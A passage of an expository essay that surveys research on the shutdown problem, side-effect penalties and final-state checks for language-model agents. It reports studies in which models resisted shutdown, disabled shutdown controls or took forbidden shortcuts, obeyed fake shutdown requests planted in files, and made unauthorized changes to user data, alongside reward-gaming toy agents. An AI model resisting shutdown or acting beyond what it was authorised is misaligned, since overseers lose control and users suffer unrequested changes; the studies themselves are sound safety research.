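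In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes what this kind of counting can show. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it, even though the agent does nothing there but count sheep. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on its actual values, not on shuffled versions of them.

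Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They take all the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training and consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or reach n other states that it can keep returning to. If future rewards count for nearly as much as present ones, the agent avoids shutdown under a fraction n/(n + 1) of those reward functions, or 90 per cent when there are nine such states. An agent rewarded for a vase being whole may therefore avoid shutdown if training never included one, because it may not have learned that the reward continues afterwards.

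The argument assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward that fits its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects this assumption because trained systems apply what they have learned to similar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake, even if it has never encountered one.

### Training for neutrality about episode length

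Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, studies agents that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it themselves. As Thorstad sets it out, Thornley's theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it is indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed, it will prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will press the button itself. When scoring stops at shutdown, the first case describes a vase agent with lasting pay, and the second describes an event-based agent that has finished its task and is still losing points.

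Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what an agent can learn from a request to shut down. An agent that wants to respect human preferences may take the request as a warning and prefer to comply. An agent whose only goal is a fixed reward for an intact vase has no such reason to comply, because the request does not change that reward.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, try to remove the preference for a longer episode. As Thorstad describes their method, the agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. They measure its neutrality about length by

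Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(L = l | π) log₂ Pr(L = l | π)

where π is the policy, L is the length of the episode and the sum covers all possible lengths. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A separate usefulness score compares the number of coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in an episode of that length. In small gridworlds, the trained agents achieved near-optimal scores on both measures.

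Thorstad argues that the method sacrifices performance. In his example, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent extends the episode to collect both coins on the board, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. Adding more coins that take longer to reach can make the loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

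In the vase example, the designer loses nothing if the agent stops after it has put the vase on a shelf. The drawback of neutrality is that the agent has no reason to avoid an episode that ends before the rescue. A neutral agent also still has a reason to guard the vase, because among episodes of 20 steps it prefers those in which the owner leaves the vase alone.

### Shutdown tests on language models

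Experiments with language models show how some trained systems respond to shutdown during a task, but they do not compare state-based rewards with event-based ones. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Thorstad summarizes, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

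An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of DeepMind offered a different explanation in 2025. According to Thorstad, they found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to allow the shutdown. The models also stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them, which would be surprising if they had been trying to preserve themselves. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that resistance persisted mainly in one model. The high initial rates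 are therefore weak evidence of a drive for self-preservation, but they do show that some models continued an assigned task when their instructions conflicted.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to reduce such ambiguity. They gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In one task, a model had to save a training run before a cost-control system ended it, and the shortcut was to disable the shutdown controls. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times.

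The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The overall rate also includes shortcuts such as taking another team's cloud credits, so it does not measure shutdown resistance.

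The most recent of these experiments comes from *ShutdownMod*, by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models how to proceed. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified for programming and Terminal-Bench 2 for command-line tasks, and from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations with developers. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its authorized operator.

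The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature check, and hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read. The Terminal-Bench results show why it is hard to interpret a model's resistance to an unverified request.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a false request |
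|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models could not check the sender, Gemini usually obeyed false requests. Qwen ignored all the false requests but also continued after nearly half the genuine ones. Suspicion does not explain every failure, because on SWE-chat 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature.

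Another model classified the reasons given in the non-compliant responses. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6 per cent called the request suspicious and 22 per cent put the task first. On SWE-bench, 14.4 per cent said the work was nearly finished, and about half gave no reason. In one case, Kimi confirmed a request but asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its completed fix. Such explanations may not reveal what caused the behaviour, but they fit an incentive to finish the task better than one to keep earning afterwards. In all three sets of recordings, non-compliance was lowest when the request said that the team had cancelled the task, leaving no work to finish.

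## Why the reward cannot list what the agent should not do

In the state-based remedy, the designer specifies which states count as a completed task, and a penalty on changes covers the rest of the world. This division makes sense only if the list of things the agent should leave alone is much longer than the list of states that complete the task. For example, the reward can specify a rescued vase in one line, but the things the agent should leave alone while rescuing it include the lamp, the carpet, the cat and the visitor's coat, and that list grows with each new object.

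The designer can also forget some consequences of the task, as in the cancer example, but she knows where to look for them because they all follow from the task. She has no similar way to narrow the search for things the agent should not do.

### The frame problem

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program needs rules about what each action changes and some way to determine what each action leaves the same.

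*The Frame Problem Today* (1987), a later draft by McCarthy, defines the frame problem as how to describe what actions do without having to state every fact that doesn't change. In its example, a program can move or paint blocks. Under one rule, moving a block changes its position. The rule doesn't cover colour, so a program that reasons only from its rules cannot infer that a red block is still red after a move.

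Rules about what each action leaves unchanged soon outnumber rules about what it changes. Suppose there are 10 actions and 100 facts that can change, and each action changes two of them. The programmer needs 20 rules for what changes and 980 for what doesn't. If she adds one more fact, such as whether a window is open, she may need ten more rules, one for each action.

Krakovna and colleagues see the same difficulty in reward design, where the designer would have to consider every aspect of the environment that the agent should not affect. But unlike a program with missing rules, which cannot predict the colour of the block, a reinforcement learning agent may correctly predict that the vase will break and still break it, because the reward gives the vase no value. A better model of the world therefore doesn't solve the designer's problem.

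A default helps both the program and the agent. The program can assume that a fact stays the same unless a rule changes it, and an agent with an impact penalty avoids a change unless the task reward makes it worthwhile. The default works better for the program, because moving a block almost never changes its colour, while an impact penalty discourages many changes that people welcome.

### Adding a penalty for each mistake

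Designers usually deal with side effects by watching the agent and adding a penalty for each unwanted thing it does. Krakovna and colleagues object that this is tedious and does not prevent side effects the designer has neither foreseen nor observed.

Penalizing damage only after seeing it works slowly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a house contains 200 things that a robot could damage, and the robot has a 1 per cent chance of damaging each one in each run, so it causes two accidents per run on average. After 50 test runs, the designer has seen and penalized damage to about 79 things. If the robot now avoids all 79, it still causes about 1.2 accidents per run. The designer needs about 300 runs to bring the rate down to one accident in ten runs.

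Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that she notices all the damage and that a new penalty never sends the robot along a path with new hazards. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its planning model omits this effect. The paper proposes learning from the user's feedback or changing the environment. Krakovna and colleagues expect the success of learning from human feedback to depend on how varied the settings are where people give it, and on how well the agent generalizes from those settings.

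They also expect more capable systems to be better at finding gaps in hand-written rules. They argue that without a general method, people could use AI systems only in narrow domains where a designer can list everything the agent should not do.

### Rewarding the ability to do other tasks

Side effects matter partly because somebody may want the agent to do another task in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room, for example, cannot put flowers in it later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore tested a general method in 2020 that adds a reward for how well the agent could still do an unknown future task.

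Each future task is to reach some goal state, which brings a reward of 1. If the agent is N steps away from the goal, the task is worth γᴺ now. In a world without chance events, the extra reward in state s is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) γ^Nᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, Nᵢ(s) is the distance to its goal, and β is the weight on future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because 1 − γ is the chance that the task ends at any given step. Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible state the same probability of being the goal, so the designer doesn't have to list any tasks.

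A common reversibility reward, which rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state, is equivalent to having a single future task. It shares the weakness of the unreachability penalty. Once the agent has broken an egg for an omelette, it can no longer return to the starting state, so it loses no further reward by setting fire to the kitchen.

The experiments tested for side effects in three kinds of gridworld. In Vase, the shortest path to the goal runs through a vase. In Box, the shortest path requires pushing a box into a corner permanently, and a slightly longer one requires pushing it to the right. Soko-coin has two or three boxes and the same number of coins. The agent has to collect all the coins, and it can reach them sooner by pushing boxes into positions from which it cannot recover the boxes.

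Krakovna and colleagues trained the agents with Q-learning and averaged results over the last 1,000 episodes. For each method, they tried eight values of β from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest at which the agent still earned its full task reward. A designer could follow this 2020 rule because it needs only the task reward. In the 2019 Vase experiment, they had chosen the weight using a score that no real designer would have.

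Calculating the future-task reward exactly for the board with three boxes took more memory than was available. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also trained a small neural network to estimate the value of reaching one state from another, using goals drawn from 100 stored states the agent had encountered. When choosing β for these agents, they accepted 90 per cent of the task reward. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

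| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin-2 | Soko-coin-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned approximation | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Reversibility helped only in Vase, the one board where the agent could finish without doing anything irreversible. In Box, the agent ends up on the far side of the box even if it pushes the box to the right, so it cannot restore the starting state either way. In Soko-coin, the coins disappear when the agent collects them. The future-task agent could still lose reward on these boards, because some future tasks involved moving the boxes.

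The approximation removed 88 per cent of the side effects in Vase, 78 per cent in Box, about 74 per cent with two boxes and 65 per cent with three. Its performance fell as the boards became more complicated, and even the board with three boxes is very small.

NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its reviews, in which one reviewer feared that an agent might never use eggs for breakfast in case somebody wanted a cake later. The rule for choosing β deals with this on any one board because it excludes weights that stop the agent from doing its task. Another reviewer thought that a robot in a museum would need a separate future task for every statue. A uniform choice among all states already covers the statues. Ten statues, each whole or broken, have 1,024 possible combinations, and breaking one statue puts half of them out of reach. However, the number of combinations doubles with every statue,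 which soon makes the exact calculation impossible.

### The sushi test

An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible may also stop people from making those tasks impossible. On the Sushi board, a dish of sushi moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats it at the end of the belt. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, and the fastest path doesn't disturb the sushi. The exact future-task agent took a longer path and moved the sushi off the belt in every episode, because once the sushi was eaten, the agent could not do any task involving it.

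Krakovna and colleagues work out when this pays in a world with only two states, which we can think of as sushi whole and sushi eaten. If the agent keeps the sushi whole, it can still reach either state later. If it lets the person eat, only the second remains. It gains by interfering whenever

F(whole) > (1 − γ) F(eaten)

With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless future tasks that need the sushi eaten are at least 100 times as likely as those that need it whole.

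Comparing the agent with a baseline policy removes this incentive. The designer imagines a second agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode and then attempts the same future task. The real agent receives the reward only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the imagined one needs n′, the reward is γ to the power of the larger number. In the imagined world the person has eaten the sushi, so the second agent can never complete a task that needs whole sushi. Such tasks give no reward, whatever the real agent does.

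With the baseline, the exact agent left the sushi alone. The approximate agent interfered 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the baseline, and its side effects on the other boards did not change. The agents learned from experience what happened when they did nothing, and assumed that nothing changed in states where they had not yet tried doing nothing, so they did not need a perfect model of inaction.

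However, a future-task reward does not replace a state-based task reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that in a world without chance events it produces the same incentives as relative reachability. In the 2019 experiment, agents with the discounted relative reachability penalty put the rescued vase back on the belt. A future-task reward protects the lamp and the carpet without a list, but the designer still has to specify that she wants the vase whole.

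### What other people can still do

The future-task reward measures what the agent could do next. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) instead measures what other people could do, since they may have different abilities and needs. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra reward based on the total reward others can expect to earn from the state it leaves behind. The designer supplies a set of possible value functions for those people, with a probability for each.

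This approach was tested in a simulated kitchen, where one cook follows another and each step subtracts 1 point. The test compared it with a version of Krakovna's method that had no baseline policy and assumed the next cook had the first cook's abilities. The table shows how many extra steps the next cook needed.

| Situation | No extra reward | Agent's own future tasks | Next cook's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
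| The fridge is open and the food will spoil | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| The next cook has a peanut allergy | Cannot finish | Cannot finish | 0 |
| The next cook is shorter and needs the salt | Cannot finish | 1 | 0 |
| The next cook needs a hot oven | 0 | −2 | −2 |

An agent that imagined doing the next task itself wiped the kitchen clean but did not disinfect it, because it had no allergy. It also put the salt on the top shelf, which it could reach easily. Under both methods, the agent went beyond avoiding harm by taking one step to preheat the oven, which saved the next cook two steps.

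The result depends on the designer's knowledge of other people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent given the wrong value functions may fail to accommodate people or even harm them, and that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. The result also depends on the weight given to other people's rewards. In another test, an agent with a very high weight on the next person's reward carried so much material for that person that the average reward of the two fell.

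The agent receives the extra reward only when it finishes, so if it expects that reward to be negative, it may do better by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, finishing is possible and the task reward is negative at every step. A state-based task reward does not meet the last condition because it is positive for as long as the task stays complete, so a designer who combined it with the extra reward could not rely on their proof.

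### Evidence that people have already left

A robot can also learn about people from what they did before it arrived. Shah and colleagues developed a method that compares many possible reward functions for the person who lives in a room and finds which of them would make the room's present state most likely.

Suppose a person who didn't care about a vase would have a 10 per cent chance of breaking it on any day, while one who cared never would. After 30 days, the chance of finding the vase whole is about 4 per cent if she doesn't care and 100 per cent if she does. If the robot initially considered both equally likely and then finds the vase whole, it should be about 96 per cent sure that she cares. The method makes this inference for all features of the room at once, adding up the probabilities of every history that could have led to the present state. The robot then acts on a weighted sum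 of the inferred reward and the one the designer wrote.

Inferring a reward from the state of the world gives the robot information about the changes people want, which an impact penalty lacks. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running, but the designer had rewarded only standing by a door. The robot saw that the person had used up one battery and that the train was running, so it inferred that she wanted the train to run, and replaced the battery. Robots penalized for changing things or for making states unreachable let the train stop, because their penalties treated using a battery as a side effect. In another test, the robot saw apples in a basket and harvested more with no written reward. The inferred reward also depends on states, so a robot that had learned to value whole vases would have a lasting reason not to destroy one it had rescued.

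The method fails when the person's behaviour left no evidence of what she wants. In a room where the vase stood far from her usual path, the vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the robot did not know where she had started, it also considered paths on which she would have come across the vase, so it avoided the vase. Shah and colleagues give the larger example of oxygen, which people need in the air but did not put there. The inferred reward also tends to favour the present state of the room, so it can conflict with a task that requires changing the room.

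Shah and colleagues supplied the list of features by hand and gave the robot an exact model of how the room worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned components and moved from gridworlds to simulated robots. Its agent could reproduce a skill from a single state that a skilled agent had reached. This result concerns what an agent should do, which is easier for a designer to specify than what it should not do.

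The written reward is evidence of another kind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer chooses a reward because it works well in the environments she has in mind. If w is her true reward and w̃ is the one she wrote, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(κ · V)

where V is the value, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and κ measures how good she is at choosing rewards. An agent can use this to work backwards from w̃ to the rewards she might have meant.

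In one experiment, the designer trained a robot on maps of dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. Rewards that gave lava a very low, zero or very high value all produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot could not infer lava's value from the written reward. It therefore compared paths by their lowest value under any plausible reward. For example, if the straight path is worth 5 points plus the value of the lava, which could be anything from −10 to 10, its lowest value is −5. A detour worth 3 points is better, so the robot takes it.

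This robot avoided lava more often than one that took the reward literally, even when it saw only raw measurements with no indicator for lava. It did less well when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The written reward then applied to the labels, and the robot struggled to find a reward on the raw measurements that would explain the same behaviour. The robot would also detour around a pot of gold, which is equally unfamiliar. As Krakovna and colleagues note, the method deals with side effects that come from new situations. If the training room had contained a vase on the shortest path, and the designer had not noticed it breaking, the robot would by the same reasoning take her unchanged reward as evidence that she didn't mind.

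### Asking before changing anything

If a robot cannot infer which changes people accept, it can ask. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, several boxes and several doors. The robot may change only the features that its user has explicitly permitted, so anything she forgets to mention is off limits, which can make the robot less useful but not dangerous.

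Since a user will not answer hundreds of questions, Zhang and colleagues have the robot choose its questions by minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the reward the robot gets and the reward it could have gotten if it had known all the permissions. The robot asks the question that makes the largest possible regret as small as possible.

Suppose a route that changes nothing is worth 2 points, a route over the carpet is worth 10, and a route that moves a box is worth 7. The robot may ask the user for permission to do one of these things. If it asks about the carpet and she says no, it earns 2 points, which is 5 fewer than it could have earned if she would have let it move the box. If it asks about the box and she says no, it earns 8 fewer than it could have if she would have let it cross the carpet. It therefore asks about the carpet, because the possible loss is smaller.

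A short version of the work, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), reports that the method is faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best known heuristic. Another paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers a robot that has no plan it knows to be safe. The robot tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible.

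The designer still has to divide the world into features. Krakovna and colleagues count this as an extra burden on her, both in this method and in the one by Shah and colleagues. If the description of the building leaves out the cat, the robot can't protect the cat or ask about it.

### Parts of the world that are hard to value

A designer may not want to assign a value to some parts of the world, even if she could. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give the example of a person's political beliefs. They call part of a state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to harm it through deliberate action. They remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate part instead of assigning it a value.

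The designer trains the agent on only some of the effects of its actions. She draws a causal graph and removes the arrows from the agent's actions to the delicate part of the state. She then calculates the reward as though the delicate part had developed as it would by default. An agent that manipulates somebody gains no reward from doing so, because the calculation ignores the result.

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is part of the delicate state, the agent calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still there, gets zero and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent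 takes the short path, since it responds to changes in the delicate state but doesn't try to cause them.

This is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues found that users' preferences were not stable in a simulated recommendation system, where users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The new objective slowed the change in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat.

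Vases are not stable either. An agent that walks through a vase on the shortest path has no incentive to break it, so this method has nothing to remove. The method better suits the vase on the conveyor belt, which the agent breaks on purpose to reduce its penalty. If the designer declared the vase's condition delicate, the agent would calculate the penalty from the vase's default fate and would gain nothing by putting the vase back. But a reward for each step the vase stays whole would no longer depend on the agent's actions either. The designer would have to reward lifting the vase instead, and the agent would have no reason to take care of it afterwards.

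### The pedestrian and the pigeon

Most of these methods require somebody to supply information about people's values. In the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post, she and Armstrong discussed whether a general penalty can do without it. The discussion began with her example of a car that may hit a pedestrian at a red light. Armstrong thought a penalty needs "semantic structure", meaning information about what the things in the world are, to treat a dead pedestrian as bad and a pigeon in flight as fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure already separates the two cases, because a death closes off more options.

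Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar measures, proposed a harder case in which a vehicle has to choose between driving over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have particular views about how these lives compare, and he doubted that a designer could capture those views by adjusting a few constants in a measure of lost options.

A small calculation supports his doubt. Suppose the description of the world records the pedestrian as dead or in one of nine living conditions, such as at home or at work, and records each pigeon only as alive or dead. All combinations are reachable at the start. Killing the pedestrian puts 9/10 of the states out of reach, and killing four pigeons puts out 15/16 of them. An agent that minimized the loss of reachable states would therefore run over the pedestrian to save four pigeons. With 99 living conditions, it would take seven pigeons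 to outweigh the pedestrian. The number depends on how much detail the programmer recorded, not on how people value the lives.

Turner answered by separating two aims of impact measures. One is to stop very capable AI systems from seeking power on a catastrophic scale, and he thought a clean solution to this would not need semantic structure. The other is to prevent unwanted side effects in general. He believed a general penalty could also do much to achieve this, citing the SafeLife results, but agreed that a full solution would need more information. Some effects depend on people's values, as with pigeons and cats. Others are too far away to affect the agent's options, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet.

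Holtman accepted that the first aim needs less semantic structure, but he still wanted models with at least two players because he thought power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when systems or people with different goals meet. Turner thought it might be enough to keep the AI from gaining much power, without describing anyone else's power.

Krakovna then clarified that she had been defending only her reading of the pedestrian example. She wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible, but thought impact measures probably couldn't avoid it entirely. She suggested that agents could learn much of it without direct human input, for example from how people have arranged the world, and use it to give more weight to states in which the cats and pigeons are alive.

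By then the disagreement was mostly about where the information comes from and what counts as supplying it. Holtman argued that a penalty based on a single "do not like" button already contains a lot of human knowledge, because the owner uses their judgement each time they press it. He said the same of a penalty for changing the world from its current state, provided it is the real world and not a toy one.

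## What final-state checks show in language-model agents

Software makes it easier to list what an agent should leave alone. For example, a tester can copy an online shop's order database before an agent starts work, then compare the database with the copy afterwards. The comparison shows every change, including changes nobody thought to forbid. This test is a final-state check, which means it scores an agent by the state of its environment after the agent has finished.

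Researchers use final-state checks to score language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Like a state-based reward, the score depends on the result and not on particular actions. Developers can also use the score as a reward in training.

### Comparing a database with a target

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for a simulated shop and airline. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model plays the customer. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks.

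In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, and Davis prefers whichever saves her more. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle. The testers write down this one change, and the target is the starting database with the change made. The agent's score is

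r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and r_output is 1 if the agent told Davis both amounts. Otherwise they are 0.

Suppose the agent returns the bottle but also changes the delivery address on another customer's order. It would pass a test that checked only for the return. It scores 0 when the final state is compared with the target, because one of the other 999 orders is different. A final-state check can therefore enforce prohibitions as well as requirements. Prohibitions far outnumber intended effects, but a tester who has the whole state on record doesn't need to think of each prohibition or write it out.

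The target state is a baseline that already includes the desired result. The main danger of such a baseline was that an agent might be unable to reach it, but here the testers know a series of tool calls that reaches it. Only the agent can change the database, so the database would stay in its starting state if the agent did nothing, and there are no outside events for the agent to interfere with. Reversing the return would move the database away from the target, so the agent has no incentive to undo its task. The score arrives only at the end, as with end-date rewards, but the check also counts each deviation only once, so a longer episode does not require a larger reward.

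*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer can also use tools. Its telecom tasks resemble a technical support call, where the customer might change a phone setting while the agent changes the account. The customer therefore causes some of the differences in the final state, and the target has to allow for them.

When Yao and colleagues released τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks. Those scores are now out of date, but they also introduced a second measure that is still useful, the chance that an agent passes all k attempts at the same task. An agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each attempt would pass eight in a row only 43 per cent of the time. GPT-4o passed eight in a row on about 25 per cent of the shop tasks.

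### Tasks with more than one acceptable result

An exact comparison requires a single correct final state. If Davis had two credit cards and no stated preference, the simulated customer might choose either, and the check would reject one of two equally good final databases. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that agents rarely passed. The method does not suit a request such as "find me somewhere nice to stay", which has many acceptable outcomes.

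AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, handles such variation differently. *ProST* (2025) describes it as 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. The agent writes about 50 lines of code per task on average. The testers then check the final database against several hand-written assertions, all of which must hold. Trivedi and colleagues designed these checks to cover unrequested changes as well as required ones.

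Suppose the task is to pay a friend $20. One assertion could require a new payment of $20 to the friend, without specifying the note attached to it. Another could require that no other payment exists and nothing outside the payment records has changed. The second assertion covers any number of unforeseen changes in one line, much as the comparison with a target does. But because the tester let the note vary, an agent could write an insult in it and still pass. The check cannot detect harm in any part of the state that the tester leaves free to allow for different good results.

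Other benchmarks differ on this choice. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios, each with milestones that the agent should reach and events that must not happen. This again requires someone to list the forbidden events beforehand. *When Interfaces Speak* introduces a benchmark with up to 1,000 tasks in ten domains and requires the final database to match exactly.

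*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that final-state evaluation gives only a yes-or-no result. This matters more in training than in testing. An agent that altered one extra order scores 0, and so does an agent that altered all 999. Once an agent has made an unrequested change it cannot reverse, further damage does not lower its score. The unreachability penalty has the same weakness.

A developer could instead give 1 point for the task and subtract 0.1 for each unrequested change. The agent would then have a reason to make fewer such changes, but it would still earn 0.1 points if it completed the task and made nine of them. The number of changes is also a poor measure of harm, since correcting a misspelt street in fifty addresses would be penalised fifty times as much as cancelling one urgent order.

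### Scoring unrequested changes separately

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps the two questions apart. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the testers write one set of conditions for success and a separate list of the changes that the user has authorized. If W is the set of changes the agent made and A is the set of authorized ones, the unauthorized changes are

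W \ A

which means everything in W that is not in A. The default is the same as for Zhang and colleagues' robot, which could change only what its user had permitted. A short extra list allows for routine bookkeeping, so even here the testers have to make some exceptions by hand.

The tasks contained four kinds of trap, and each of eleven language models attempted every task once. The models met the conditions for success in 89.2 per cent of runs and made unauthorized changes in 15.2 per cent. Among the successful runs, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorized change.

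| Example of a request | Unauthorized change | Rate for this kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when two emails match | Forwarding one of them without asking | 38.8% |
| Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on the internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
| Move a review to 11 a.m. | Sending new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

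The 12.8 per cent figure includes the ambiguous tasks, where the right response is to ask a question, so any change counts as unauthorized. These tasks have no conditions for success, so every run counts as successful. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorized change. By these figures, about three quarters of the "successful" runs with unauthorized changes were cases in which a model guessed what an ambiguous request meant, despite instructions to ask.

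Models that complete about the same number of tasks still differ greatly in how often they make unauthorized changes, which a test of completion alone would not reveal. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 87.6 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1 per cent, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate, at 95.5 per cent, and made unauthorized changes in 12.4 per cent.

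Unauthorized changes were about twice as common in tasks with linked records. The rate was 22.1 per cent in tasks with structures such as recurring meetings or email threads and 21.0 per cent in tasks with related records in different tools, compared with 9.4 per cent in tasks with a standalone record. *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats this as an association because the tasks also differed in other ways. One possible explanation is that linked records give an agent more opportunities to do something extra that looks helpful.

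SABench examines each change the agent made, but a comparison of the whole final state would also catch most of these cases, because a forwarded email or a new comment leaves a record. For an ambiguous request, the target would be the starting state, so any guess would fail. The comparison would miss a change that the agent later reversed.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the record

The Davis task shows where each kind of check fails. In every case in the table, the agent returns the bottle and tells Davis both amounts. The last column uses SABench's rule.

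| What else the agent does | Check for the return only | Whole final database | Every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Changes another customer's address | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Changes the address and then restores it | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Reads the other customer's order history | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Processes the return before Davis has confirmed it | Pass | Pass | Pass |

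A real shop could send a parcel to the wrong house before the agent restores the correct address. The simulated shop sends no parcels, so the mistake has no consequences there. Like a final-state check, a penalty that depends only on the agent's final impact misses mistakes that the agent undoes before the end.

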